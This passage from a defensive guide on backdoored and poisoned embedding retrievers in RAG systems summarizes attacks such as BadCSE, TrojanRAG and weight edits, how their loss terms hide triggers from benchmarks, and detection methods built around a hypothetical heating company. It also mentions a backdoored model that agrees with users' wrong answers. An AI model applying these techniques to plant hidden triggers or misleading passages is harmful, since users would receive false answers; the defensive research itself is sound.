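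| Count features that occur together in question and passage | An excess of pairs with mistakes on both sides | The topic and the document's wording | The trigger word and the new name |
| Train again without one source | A difference on questions with mistakes | A difference on the topic | A difference on requests with the word |

All of these checks require a record of where each pair came from. The heating company's engineer should store a source, a date and, where possible, an author with each of the 40,000 pairs before she merges them. Once the pairs are in one shuffled file, a strange pattern in a tenth of them is hard to trace. The record also shows whether anyone supplies both training pairs and corpus documents, which is all an attacker needs to carry out Clop and Teglia's attack.

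Comparing passages with their originals takes little effort and doesn't depend on guessing the trigger. A public question set usually takes its passages from an existing source, such as a particular copy of Wikipedia or a code repository. Long and colleagues had to alter the passages to insert the mistakes, and Li and colleagues had to rename something in the code. A program that fetches the originals and lists every difference would expose both changes. It would also list harmless changes, such as stripped formatting, and it can't check passages that have no independent original. The contractor's pairs are easy to check this way if the passages are supposed to come from the company's own manuals.

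The usual way to check a training set is a label audit, in which a reviewer reads a random sample and judges whether each passage answers its question. This works well against false labels. If 1% of the pairs are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. But an audit of any size will miss poisoned pairs whose labels are true. If a fifth of the pairs were poisoned with grammar mistakes, about 60 of the 300 would contain them, and a reviewer who followed the instructions would approve every one. Asking the reviewer whether anything about the wording is odd would add little work. It might catch mistakes as dense as those of Long and colleagues, although many honest forum posts are no better written.

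An engineer can count the questions assigned to each passage with a few lines of code. In an ordinary dataset most passages answer a handful of questions, but in the attack by Clop and Teglia one document answers all the poisoned ones. A page on resetting a boiler may legitimately answer hundreds of questions, so a high count is only a reason to read the passage. Reading the fifty most-used passages takes an afternoon. The engineer should group near-identical passages before counting, because an attacker can spread the questions over several copies. Clop and Teglia planned to try several documents with the same instruction, though their aim was to make the language model more likely to follow it. Counting by topic also helps, since a document that answers 90% of the questions about one product stands out even when its total is modest.

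### Comparing error rates between sources

A high rate of grammar mistakes is weak evidence of poisoning on its own, because some sources are badly written. A more specific sign of the grammar-mistake attack is that questions with mistakes tend to be paired with passages that also contain mistakes.

Suppose that 30% of the questions and 5% of the passages in clean forum data contain a mistake, and that the two are unrelated. Mistakes should then occur on both sides in 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of the pairs, or 300 of the 20,000. If an attacker has poisoned a fifth of the dataset, about 4,240 pairs will have mistakes on both sides, 4,000 of them poisoned and 240 clean. That is fourteen times the expected number, so a standard grammar checker should detect the excess even if it misses half of the mistakes. The engineer can run the same count on the staff's and the contractor's pairs to see what is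 normal for the company's subject.

An excess can arise without an attack. If the passages are forum replies, for example, people who write carelessly may be answering each other. Even then, a retriever could learn from the data to match mistakes with mistakes, and someone who later plants ungrammatical passages would benefit just the same.

The bigger weakness is that one has to know what to count. Long and colleagues don't treat grammar correction as a defence for this reason, since victims don't know that grammar is the trigger. The answer is to count many things. For each common word in the questions, a program can list the words that appear far more often in the correct passages for those questions than elsewhere. Most of the pairings will be sensible, such as "boiler" with "pressure", but the attack on code search would be obvious. Its training set had 412,178 pairs, and if 6.28% of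 the requests contained "file", as in the test data, the same unusual name would appear in about 26,000 pieces of code and almost nowhere else. This method would miss a trigger that is a style, a dialect or a tone unless someone thought to measure it.

Any such detector is worth running on data known to be clean first. One of the three tools that Li and colleagues tried removed 55% to 70% of the planted code, but only by accident, since it flagged exactly the same words when the collection contained no planted code.

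### Training without one source

The engineer can also test how the pairs change the model, without reading them. She fine-tunes one copy of the laboratory's original retriever on all three sources and another on all but the forum dataset. She then gives both models the same questions and reads the cases where their top results differ.

The Contriever comparison comes closest to testing this method. The clean model returned a planted passage in the top 25 for 9% of the ungrammatical questions, and the backdoored model did so for 36%. The researchers could easily see this difference because they knew which questions to ask and which passages to look for. It would not have shown up in averages over ordinary questions.

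With real users' questions, the signal is faint but may be detectable. Suppose the engineer takes 5,000 questions from the company's logs, a tenth of which contain a grammar mistake, and the top-5 rates from Natural Questions apply. Planted passages would turn up for about 95 of the 500 questions with mistakes and 24 of the other 4,500. That is 2.4% of all the questions, and removing 20,000 honest pairs could easily change more results than that. The engineer therefore needs to measure how much two models differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning, for instance by leaving out a random half of the data instead. She should also sort the differences by features of the question, such as mistakes, product names and length, to see whether they are concentrated in one group. The comparison may show little if the attacker hasn't planted anything in the corpus yet.

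Leaving out one source at a time can also miss an attacker who has contributed to two. Long and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training pairs from 5% to 50%, and the attack's success generally rose with that share, but not between 15% and 30%. Removing half the poisoned pairs may therefore leave the trigger about as strong as before. When one source is clearly more trustworthy than the rest, as the support staff's pairs are here, it is better to compare a model trained on that source alone with one trained on everything.

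If the comparison points to the forum dataset, the engineer should drop it and train again from the laboratory's original model. Training the suspect model further on clean pairs is quicker, but the backdoor that Xu and colleagues built survived that.

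## Deciding whether to trust a downloaded embedding model

The heating company's engineer ran her own training, so an attacker could influence the model only through the training pairs. The publisher of a finished embedding model chooses its data, loss function, negatives and which version to upload.

Such a publisher can write the attack directly into the loss. The general form is

L = L_clean + λ · L_attack

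L_clean is the ordinary contrastive loss on clean queries. L_attack has the same form, but its queries contain the trigger, and the passages marked as correct are the ones the attacker wants returned. The weight λ sets how much L_attack contributes to the total loss.

In the library example, the trigger is the town's name and the target is the loan advertisement. The table compares three query encoders. The second moves every question to (0.2, 1.0), close to the advertisement, and the third moves only the questions that contain the town's name.

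| Query encoder | Clean loss | Attack loss | Sum with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.85 | 1.26 | 2.1 |
| Moves every question | 1.28 | 0.84 | 2.1 |
| Moves only triggered questions | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.7 |

Moving every question's embedding doesn't reduce the total loss, because the clean loss rises by as much as the attack loss falls. The total is lowest when the encoder treats questions with the trigger differently from those without it, so training tends towards that behaviour. The clean term therefore keeps the model useful and hides the backdoor. It can also make the model better than the one the attacker started with, which gives people a reason to download it.

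### Choosing partners for triggered sentences

An early attack of this kind, BadCSE, shows how much a publisher can do by choosing the pairs. *Apple of Sodom* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which a trusted laboratory releases a general language model, and a third party fine-tunes it to produce better sentence vectors, adds a backdoor and uploads the result. The researchers fine-tuned and backdoored BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, using rare tokens as triggers.

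Contrastive training pulls each sentence's embedding towards that of a partner with the same meaning. BadCSE keeps the partners of clean sentences but replaces the partners of sentences that contain the trigger, in one of two ways.

In the targeted version, the attacker chooses one target sentence and pairs every triggered sentence with it. If the training data also contains a sentence with the same meaning as the original, the attacker uses that sentence as a negative. Training then moves the triggered sentence's embedding towards the target's and away from its original meaning.

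In the untargeted version, the partner is the embedding of the same sentence without the trigger, with the sign of every coordinate reversed. The library question's embedding would change from (1.0, 0.2) to (−1.0, −0.2), and the scores would change from 0.96, 0.78 and 0.28 to −0.96, −0.78 and −0.28. The loan advertisement would then rank first and the opening hours last.

Chen and colleagues tested the untargeted version on two sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They scored how closely the model's ranking of the pairs matched the human ranking, from −100 (opposite order) to 100 (same order). The table shows the results for pairs in which one sentence contained a trigger.

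| Training data | Test set | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled sentences | STS-B | 79.31 | −71.01 |
| Unlabelled sentences | SICK-R | 66.12 | −56.93 |
| Labelled pairs | STS-B | 85.66 | −82.21 |
| Labelled pairs | SICK-R | 79.60 | −74.62 |

The trigger nearly reversed the ranking. Without the trigger, the backdoored model trained on labelled pairs scored 86.19 on STS-B, compared with 86.31 for a clean model trained the same way and 49.86 for plain BERT. Someone who replaced BERT with the backdoored model would have seen a large and genuine improvement.

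Chen and colleagues report a 97.70% success rate for the targeted version, which is probably an average similarity of about 0.98 between triggered sentences and the target sentence. It is not the share of triggered sentences that reached the target. The figure matches the average of two scores for the model trained on labelled pairs, 97.34 on STS-B and 98.05 on SICK-R. They define these scores in one place as the similarity between triggered sentences and the target sentence, and in another as a rank correlation. The second definition can't be right as written, because they gave every pair the same label, which leaves no order to compare. In a retriever, a similarity that high would normally put a passage with the target's vector near the top of the results, but they didn't test retrieval.

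BERT first looks up a vector for each token in a table and then processes these vectors in 12 layers. Swapping these parts between the backdoored model and the clean one showed that the backdoor was in the layers. Triggered sentences got normal vectors when the table came from the backdoored model and the layers from the clean one, and got the attacker's vectors when the combination was reversed. Replacing or inspecting the token table would therefore not have helped a victim.

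### What a system built on the vectors inherits

Chen and colleagues tested whether the backdoor passed to other systems by training simple classifiers on the vectors for six tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. The attacker had no part in this training and didn't know the tasks.

With the untargeted attack, the classifiers lost most of their accuracy on triggered sentences. On customer reviews, accuracy fell from 88.87% to 19.28%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. With the targeted attack, the classifiers gave triggered sentences the same label as the target sentence 92% to 100% of the time on five tasks. On the sixth task, telling subjective from objective sentences, the rate was 57%, barely above guessing. The target sentence was an enthusiastic remark about a film. The review classifiers rated it clearly positive, but the sixth classifier had low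 confidence in its label for the target, and therefore for every triggered sentence mapped to the same embedding.

An attacker who doesn't know what the victim will build can't be sure what effect a targeted attack will have. An untargeted attack doesn't require that knowledge, because it only has to make the model produce wrong vectors.

The embedding model stayed frozen in all these tests, so they show that a backdoor can affect anything built on the model's vectors, but not that it survives further training of the model. The evidence that it can survive comes from later work on retrievers, such as the attack by Xu and colleagues. An inventory should still list every use of an embedding model. If the heating company also used its retriever's model to sort support tickets and find duplicate complaints, one backdoored download would affect all three uses.

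### Keeping several triggers apart

Two years later, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, applied the same general form to a retriever. Their attacker publishes a retriever together with a knowledge base that contains planted passages, and presents the package as an easy way to give a language model new knowledge. The retriever responds to several triggers, each with its own set of passages. One trigger might lead to passages that name the wrong person, and another to passages that give the wrong place. The total loss is the clean loss plus one attack loss per trigger:

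L = L_clean + L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

In each attack loss, the positive passages for a triggered question are texts that a language model wrote to support the false answer. The attackers also extract subject-relation-object facts from these texts and use them as additional positives. The negatives are unrelated passages from the knowledge base.

The triggers must not interfere with each other. Suppose the library's attacker wants the town's name to bring up loan advertisements and the mayor's name to bring up casino advertisements. If both names raise the same extra coordinate from 0 to 1, and both kinds of advertisement have a 1 there, either name adds 1 to the score of every advertisement, and the top two results might be one of each kind. If each name and its advertisements have their own coordinate, the town's name adds 1 × 1 to the scores of the loan advertisements and 1 × 0 to the scores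 of the casino advertisements. Directions like these, whose inner product is zero, are orthogonal, and Cheng and colleagues aim for this separation when they train the triggers.

Mixed results are a bigger problem for an attacker who plants false answers than for one who plants advertisements. A language model that receives two passages naming different people may detect the contradiction, and according to Cheng and colleagues, confusing passages can make it refuse to answer. They therefore use different triggers for different types of question, such as "who" and "where", and direct all questions of one type to a single answer.

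In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) later tested a retriever without this separation. They used Cheng and colleagues' method to train it to return two kinds of planted text for the same trigger, but one kind filled the results and the other never appeared.

TrojanRAG leaves the language model unchanged because many commercial models are available only through a paid interface. An attacker can't alter those models' weights or calculate how a small change in the prompt would affect the answer. But the attacker does control the retriever's weights, and the retriever's scores change smoothly during training. If the retriever puts a convincing false passage in the prompt, a language model that relies on retrieved text will repeat it. The same retriever can therefore mislead any language model the victim chooses, and an audit of that model won't reveal the attack because the model is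 unchanged.

On triggered questions from Natural Questions, four language models from 2024 or earlier gave answers that exactly matched the attacker's between 76.5% and 90% of the time, whether the triggers were rare tokens or everyday phrases. When Dai and colleagues repeated the attack with GPT-4o mini and a prompt written to make it check what it read, the rate was 41% or 42%. The planted passages still filled the top five results, so the retriever was as compromised as before and the lower rate came entirely from the language model. A cautious prompt is useful as a second defence, but it doesn't make an untrustworthy retriever safe.

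### Editing a few weights for chosen questions

An attacker can also take a finished model and change only a few of its weights so that certain questions get new vectors. Those questions act as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need a separate one.

*Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on recent embedding models. The researchers edited Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3, two popular public models. They tested 100 questions per dataset, and each corpus held 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, including five for each question that gave a false answer. The table gives the average number of these five that reached the top five results. The middle column covers an attacker who leaves the model unaltered and uses its weights to reword the passages, as in *PoisonedRAG*.

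| Retriever | Question set | Unedited | Unedited, reworded passages | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | MS MARCO | 1.87 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Qwen3 | Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.53 | 4.93 |
| Qwen3 | HotpotQA | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| BGE-M3 | MS MARCO | 2.41 | 4.68 | 4.89 |
| BGE-M3 | Natural Questions | 3.18 | 4.84 | 4.90 |
| BGE-M3 | HotpotQA | 4.87 | 5.00 | 4.99 |

On HotpotQA the attacker hardly needed to edit the model, because passages written to answer a question tend to rank highly for it anyway. On the other two datasets, the edit worked much better than planting the passages alone, but only slightly better than rewording them. Its main advantage is that the passages can stay in ordinary prose. In an example from the study, the reworded passages began with code fragments and stray characters, which a filter or an attentive editor would notice.

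The effect on final answers was largest on MS MARCO, a set of real search queries. With the passages planted but the retriever unedited, two language models gave the false answer to 29% and 47% of the questions. Editing the retriever raised these rates to 78% and 93%. Both language models are old and had about seven billion parameters, so current ones may well give the false answer less often.

Editing a model requires little data. The attacker needs the chosen questions, the competing passages and the original model's results for some ordinary questions, but not the publisher's training data. Liu and colleagues changed 9.4 million weights, or 1.6% of the Qwen3 model, while LoRA, a common lightweight fine-tuning method, affected 14.8% in their comparison. Calculating the main edit on one GPU took 19 minutes for 10 questions and 44 minutes for 300.

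Editing a model saves less computing time over training than these figures suggest. Dai and colleagues first train a helper model that turns a requested change into an edit. This took 338 seconds for a single question, compared with an average of 679 seconds for the training-based attacks they tried. For 25 questions it took more than four hours. Once the helper is trained, applying an edit takes under three seconds, so an attacker can upload revised versions of a model with little effort, and an operator can't rely on tests of an earlier version.

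An edit also reaches fewer queries than a trigger, because it covers only the questions on the attacker's list and others close to them. Dai and colleagues had a language model reword each target question in five ways, and the planted text still reached the top five results more than 99% of the time. When one edit covered 25 questions, the planted text reached the top five for at least 95% of them. A list that long is enough to harm a company if the attacker can predict what its customers ask, such as how to contact support or whether a product is safe. It would be little use against a research archive where few questions recur.

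The two studies edited models with at most about 600 million parameters, so they give no direct evidence about embedding models with several billion. Larger models are trained with the same kind of loss, and nothing in the method obviously depends on size, but the attack rates measured on small models may not hold for larger ones.

### Four places to get a model

All these attacks need someone who can change the model before the operator installs it. The operator always has to trust some of the people who could do this, and which ones depends on where the model comes from.

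| Source | Who could still have planted a backdoor | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Original file from a known publisher | The publisher, its data suppliers, anyone who takes over its account | May be weaker on a special subject or language |
| Model with reproducible training | Suppliers of the published data, the publisher of any starting model | Repeating the training takes computing power and skill |
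| Trusted base with own fine-tuning | The base's publisher and its suppliers, suppliers of the new pairs | Needs good pairs and staff time |
| Hosted model | The provider, its suppliers, and whoever prepares each update | The operator can't inspect the weights |

A known publisher is unlikely to sabotage its model deliberately, because it would risk its reputation and often its paying customers. Researchers also study popular models, so they have some chance of finding a crude backdoor. But a large number of satisfied users is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because users who never type the trigger won't notice the backdoor. The publisher may also have trained the model on pairs from strangers, which would expose it to the grammar-mistake attack.

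A publisher's reputation covers only its own files. Dai and colleagues found more than 355 fine-tuned versions of BGE-M3 on Hugging Face and 67 quantised ones, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Many of these probably work as described, but their names can make them look more official than they are. Operators rarely have a good reason to download a quantised copy from a stranger, since they can usually make one from the original with standard tools.

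Reproducible training is the strongest check on the publisher. If the data, the code and the starting model are public, someone else can repeat the training without any hidden attack loss. The two models are unlikely to match exactly, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order and the small differences this causes grow during training. An edit to 1.6% of the weights could be mistaken for these differences, so an operator who has retrained the model should use the new copy instead of trying to prove that the old one is clean.

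Repeating a model's training is often impossible. Liu and colleagues note that publishers typically don't release a retriever's training data, which may be private or proprietary. Training on the same data would also reintroduce any poisoning in it.

Fine-tuning a trusted base model removes the third party in the BadCSE scenario. Chen and colleagues built their backdoored model with a public training method and public datasets, which a victim could have used to train an equally good clean model. A company with a few thousand reliable training pairs may get most of the benefit of a specialised download by fine-tuning, but it still needs to be able to trust both the base model and the pairs.

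A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and the operator sends it texts and receives vectors. The operator doesn't have to download anything from strangers, and a contract can name who is responsible if something goes wrong. Outsiders also can't practise attacks on the exact weights unless the provider runs a public checkpoint, which is worth asking about. But the operator can't compare the weights with a reference model or run any scan that needs them, and has to send documents and users' questions to another company.

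Hosted models can also change without notice. An operator can detect many changes by storing the vectors of a few hundred fixed texts and comparing them with newly requested ones every day. A new version would usually shift many of these vectors, and the operator would then have to recompute the vectors for the whole corpus. This test will probably miss an edit aimed at a few questions, because such an edit leaves most other vectors almost unchanged.

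For most operators, the best starting point is the original file from a known publisher, which they can fine-tune themselves if tests show they need to. A hosted model makes sense for a company that has nobody to maintain its own and whose texts aren't confidential. Reproducible training is worth the expense mainly when a wrong passage could injure someone or a capable attacker has a reason to target that operator specifically.

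### A tempting download

Suppose the heating company opens an office in Spain. Its current model handles Spanish only moderately well, and the engineer finds a version of the same model that an unknown account has fine-tuned on Spanish technical texts. The fine-tuned version has 70,000 downloads and a good benchmark score. She writes 500 Spanish questions with known correct passages and uses them to compare three models. The figures are invented.

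| Model | Correct passage in the top five |
|---|---|
| Laboratory's original | 405 of 500 (81%) |
| Unknown account's Spanish version | 430 of 500 (86%) |
| Laboratory's original, fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs from the Spanish support staff | 424 of 500 (85%) |

The download is clearly better than the original, but only six questions better than the company's own version, and a different set of 500 questions could easily reverse that lead. She should choose the in-house version, because such a small and uncertain gain doesn't justify trusting someone the company can't identify, who could know from the public wiki which passages the index contains.

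If that version had reached only 82%, the choice would be harder. She could collect more pairs, or ask the account's owner for the training data and fine-tune the laboratory's original model herself. An honest owner may well agree. If the owner refuses or doesn't reply, the company could still use the downloaded model for a low-risk task, such as suggesting related articles on its website, but should keep it out of the assistant that tells customers what to do when they smell gas.

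## What a good accuracy score does and does not show

The Spanish version that the heating company's engineer was considering put a correct passage in the top five for 86% of her 500 questions. Most people choose an embedding model by scores like this, measured on their own questions or on public benchmarks. BEIR is a collection of retrieval test sets on subjects such as finance and medicine, and MTEB is a broader benchmark that ranks embedding models on retrieval and other tasks. Question-answering sets such as Natural Questions are used the same way. All of these scores are averages over many queries.

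### Why the average barely moves

The average changes by the share of queries that contain the trigger, multiplied by the average loss on those queries. For one of the backdoors built by Xu and colleagues, both numbers are available. The trigger is a common English word that occurs in 0.8% of the questions in TriviaQA, so a test of 1,000 questions contains about eight of them. On triggered questions, the quality of the final answers fell by about 25 points out of 100. The average therefore falls by

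0.008 × 25 = 0.2 points

Chance alone can move an accuracy score by much more than 0.2 points. For an accuracy of 65% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 points. Testing the same clean model on two different samples of 1,000 questions would often give scores two points apart. An operator would need to test each model on about 455,000 questions for a 0.2-point drop to equal two standard errors of the difference between their scores.

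Doing more damage per query wouldn't lower the average score much further, because the average can't fall by more than the share of triggered queries. A retriever that failed on all eight triggered questions would lose at most 0.8 points. With a rare-token trigger, the benchmark has no triggered queries and the loss is zero. The trigger word used by Xu and colleagues is more common in MuSiQue, another question set, but it still occurs in only 3% of the questions there, which would lower the average by 0.75 points.

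Grammar mistakes are a more common trigger. On Natural Questions, Long and colleagues' backdoored retriever found a correct passage for 67.37% of the clean questions and 47.89% of those with mistakes. If a tenth of a company's customers made such mistakes, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.9 points. Part of that drop would occur even without a backdoor, since badly worded questions are harder to answer. An operator who noticed the drop would probably blame the wording.

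### Clean scores of backdoored retrievers

The table compares each backdoored retriever with the clean one from the same study, using only clean queries.

| Study | Test | Measure | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Natural Questions | Correct passage in top 5 | 68.50% | 67.37% |
| Long and colleagues | WebQuestions | Correct passage in top 5 | 59.50% | 59.74% |
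| Long and colleagues | CuratedTREC | Correct passage in top 5 | 69.88% | 68.88% |
| Long and colleagues | TriviaQA | Correct passage in top 5 | 70.51% | 71.09% |
| Long and colleagues | SQuAD | Correct passage in top 5 | 33.48% | 34.06% |
| Xu and colleagues, useful evidence suppressed | HotpotQA, Contriever | F1 of the answer | 51.01 | 52.93 |
| Xu and colleagues, one document promoted | HotpotQA, E5 | F1 of the answer | 59.41 | 57.04 |
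| Li and colleagues | Code search | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.614 | 0.669 |
| Dai and colleagues, one question edited | Average of 13 BEIR sets | NDCG@100 | 40.1 | 39.7 |

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Mean reciprocal rank gives a query 1 point if the correct result comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. NDCG@100 is higher when a retriever places relevant passages near the top of the first 100.

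Five of the nine scores went up. The drop on CuratedTREC is about seven questions out of 700, and the drop on Natural Questions is about what chance would produce between two samples of that size. The backdoored code retriever scored higher than the other one, so anyone choosing between them by score would have picked it.

In Xu and colleagues' attack that suppressed useful evidence, the backdoored models scored within 1.92 points of the originals on clean questions, and the largest change was a gain. Their attack that promoted one document lowered scores somewhat more, by up to 2.37 points in their main test. But the unmodified E5 retriever scored 55.51 in one of their HotpotQA experiments and 59.41 in another, a wider gap than either backdoor caused. An operator therefore can't check a downloaded model by comparing its score with a published one. A valid comparison requires running the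 downloaded model and the original on the same questions in the same system.

Some attacks do lower accuracy. The loss from the weight edits of Dai and colleagues grows with the number of target questions. With five edited questions, most measures on three BEIR sets fell by less than 2 points. With 25, Recall@100 (the share of relevant passages that reach the top 100) fell by 3.3 to 3.6 points, and mean reciprocal rank on HotpotQA fell by 5.2 points. The GTE model was more fragile and lost 3.5 points of Recall@100 on Natural Questions after a single edit. The grammar-mistake attack lowered Contriever's Recall@100 from 81.5% to 76.9%, a larger drop than for the retriever in the table.

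A loss of this size is noticeable beside the clean original. Without the original, 76.9% is just the score of a slightly weaker model.

### Attacks that benchmarks catch

A careless attack does lower accuracy scores noticeably. Dai and colleagues trained a retriever directly to match the target questions with the planted text, without the safeguards of their own method. Its Recall@100 on FEVER, a BEIR set of factual claims, fell from 93.6% to about 16.5%. An older attack on code search, which Li and colleagues ran for comparison, lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.614 to below 0.55.

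Uneven results are harder to interpret. When Dai and colleagues used the TrojanRAG method to train a retriever on Natural Questions, its NDCG@100 rose by 7.2 points on that dataset but fell by 4.2 on HotpotQA and 3.5 on MS MARCO. They argue that this pattern distinguishes the poisoned model from a clean one. But their clean model had no extra training on Natural Questions, and clean training on one dataset often raises scores there while lowering them on others. A fair test would compare the poisoned model with one trained on the same questions without the attack.

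Benchmarks are still worth running because they rule out clumsy attacks and models that don't work well, but a competent attacker will have run the same public benchmarks before uploading the file.

### What accuracy leaves out of the top five

Ordinary retrieval accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-k passages include a correct one, whatever else they include. Long and colleagues therefore also report safe retrieval accuracy, which additionally requires that the top-k include no planted passage.

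The difference was largest when they trained the retriever on WebQuestions with only hard negatives. Its top-5 accuracy on clean questions was 60.24%, slightly above the clean model's 59.50%. The clean model had been trained with a mixture of negatives, so the small gain means little, but the score certainly gave no warning. Yet 14.47% of the clean questions brought up a planted passage. The published rates allow a full breakdown:

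| Top five passages for a clean question | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| A correct passage and no planted one | 54.08% |
| A correct passage and a planted one | 6.16% |
| A planted passage and no correct one | 8.31% |
| Neither | 31.45% |

Ordinary accuracy is the sum of the first two rows, while safe retrieval accuracy is the first row alone. The gap widens as k grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain both kinds of passage. With the top 50 passages, ordinary accuracy was 77.81% and safe retrieval accuracy was 48.62%. A system that puts many passages in the prompt can therefore score higher on ordinary accuracy while giving the language model more planted text.

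An operator can't calculate safe retrieval accuracy for a real system, because that requires knowing which passages an attacker planted. The nearest substitute is to count how often the top-k results include passages from a source that outsiders can edit, which for the heating company is the public wiki. If one model returns wiki pages for 12% of the questions and another for 25%, the difference needs an explanation even if both models are equally accurate.

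A backdoor that promotes a single existing document has a more visible effect on clean questions. Xu and colleagues trained retrievers to return an encyclopedia article about an Italian cathedral for triggered questions. When a search agent answered 1,000 clean HotpotQA questions, the original retrievers never returned the article, but the backdoored ones returned it for 26 or 27 questions. On TriviaQA, the number rose from 0 to 18 or 22.

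The corpus has about 21 million passages, so a benign change in ranking is unlikely to bring up the same irrelevant article 26 times. The backdoored E5 model's F1 score on the same questions fell by 2.37 points, which an operator could easily dismiss.

These questions did not contain the trigger word. For the E5 model, 22 of the 26 HotpotQA runs returned the article in every round of the search. This suggests that something in the question set off the backdoor, perhaps a word close in meaning to the trigger. If so, comparing the 26 questions could help a tester guess the trigger.

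### Comparing two models on the same queries

Comparing the lists that two models return requires one corpus and a few thousand queries. Nobody has to label the correct passages, so an operator can use real questions from the logs. The method also works without access to the weights, so it is suitable for hosted models.

It does need the operator's own corpus. A public benchmark has its own passages, which don't include the one an attacker planted. It may also lack the document that a backdoor promotes, if the attacker chose that document from the victim's archive.

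*Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) uses two measures to compare the lists of passages that embedding models retrieve in RAG. Jaccard similarity is the number of passages that both lists contain divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two top-5 lists that share four passages have a similarity of 4/6 = 0.67. Rank similarity also takes order into account, so it can detect a passage that has moved from fifth place to first.

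Models without backdoors differ a lot by these measures. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) defines a document's retrievability as how often it reaches the top results over a set of queries, and notes that it varies between embedding models even for the same queries. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) tries to use such differences to identify which of 13 models a hidden system runs on, by comparing their top-3 and top-5 lists. Low overlap between two unrelated models' results is therefore not evidence of a backdoor.

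The best reference is the model that the suspect one was fine-tuned from. A third model shows how much change is normal. The heating company has the laboratory's original as the reference, its own Spanish version as the third model, and the unknown account's Spanish version as the suspect. Suppose the engineer decides to examine the download properly before anyone proposes it again. The figures that follow are invented.

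The download found a correct passage for 25 more of the 500 labelled questions than the original did. The engineer pairs the results by question and finds that the download fixed 40 of the original's failures but failed on 15 questions that the original got right. Only these 55 questions affect the difference between the models' scores, so its standard error is about √55 / 500, or 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 if she treated the scores as separate samples. Pairing makes the test more sensitive, but a drop of 0.2 points would still be far too small to detect. The greater benefit is a list of the 15 new failures, which she can read in a few minutes.

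She runs 2,000 unlabelled questions from Spanish customers through all three models and measures how much their top five passages overlap before any reranking. She then divides the queries by topic.

| Questions | Original and in-house version | Original and download |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 310 about heat pumps | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 48 that name one gas boiler | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The first row is unremarkable because the download is only slightly further from the original than the company's own version. The last row is odd because the company's own version, which also learned Spanish, treats the gas boiler like any other topic.

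**Count how often each document appears.** For every passage, she counts the lists that contain it.

| Passage | Original | In-house version | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting a boiler | 210 | 224 | 219 |
| Choosing a radiator | 41 | 55 | 60 |
| Instructions for a discontinued boiler | 3 | 4 | 49 |

The high count in the first row is harmless because all three models give similar counts. The radiator page's count rose by 19. That is about twice what chance would typically produce for counts this size, but among thousands of passages, some will change that much by luck. The count for the discontinued boiler's instructions rose from 3 to 49, far more than chance would likely produce. If 46 of those 49 lists came from the 48 questions about the gas boiler, she has found a probable trigger and its target.

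There could still be an innocent reason. The two boilers might have similar names, or the instructions might be one of the few documents already translated into Spanish. She can test the first idea by replacing the boiler's name in the questions with another product's, and the second by looking at the document. The company shouldn't use the download until she finds an explanation that also accounts for the in-house version's normal results.

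The download could have passed any test of overall accuracy. The 48 questions are 2.4% of the total, so failing all of them would have lowered its score by at most 2.4 points, about half of what it gained from its better Spanish.

### How finely to divide the queries

Dividing the queries works because the results for those that contain the trigger are no longer averaged with thousands of others. When Xu and colleagues tested 90 unmodified questions that happened to contain their trigger word, F1 fell by 13.9 to 34.7 points, depending on the retriever and question set. So ordinary question sets already contain some evidence of a natural trigger, but the overall average hides it.

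Chance is again a problem when groups are small. At 65% accuracy, the standard error is 17 points for a group of eight questions and 5 points for a group of 90. A 25-point drop could easily be due to chance in the group of eight, but that is very unlikely in the group of 90. If an important product appears in only eight logged questions, the engineer should write more questions about it before judging.

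Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an evaluator compares the models on 200 product names and flags every difference greater than two standard errors, she will flag about ten by chance. She should test the flagged names again with new questions, because a real backdoor will show the same effect and most chance differences won't.

An operator who has no suitable reference model can still look for passages that appear in unusually many lists. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) presents an open-source scanner that measures how far each document's count lies from the median, in units of the typical deviation, so that a few extreme documents don't distort the scale. It also repeats the count within topics. In a test on documents that an existing attack had built to surface for many queries, the scanner found 90% of them when it could flag 0.2% of the collection, and all of them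 at 0.4%. For the heating company's 34,000 passages, those limits would mean reading 68 or 136 passages. The page on resetting a boiler would probably be among them, since only a reference model can show that an honest page is popular for good reason. The scanner might miss a passage that surfaces only for one product name, unless its topics happened to be narrow enough.

### Backdoors that leave clean lists unchanged

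List comparison fails against some of the attacks described so far. In the grammar-mistake attack on Natural Questions, for example, the clean and backdoored retrievers returned a planted passage in the top five for the same share of clean questions, 0.53%.

On SQuAD, the rate rose from 0.20% to 1.46%, or from about 21 to 155 of the 10,600 test questions. But the attackers had planted 10,000 passages, so each appeared far less than once on average, and no single document's count would have jumped. An operator would have to group the passages by source or writing style to notice the rise.

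An edit aimed at one question is even harder to find this way, because the logs may not contain that question or a similar one. An attacker may also add the passage only after the model is in use, so the engineer should keep the reference model and repeat the comparison when the corpus changes substantially. If ordinary queries rarely contain the trigger, she will have to add likely triggers to the queries herself.

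## Choosing the trigger words and queries to test

A tester who adds likely triggers to queries has to guess them. The same would be true when testing the language model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which agrees with users' wrong answers whenever a question opens with a certain phrase. But because somebody has to type the trigger, the tester can narrow the guesses a good deal by asking who that would be.

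### Who types the trigger

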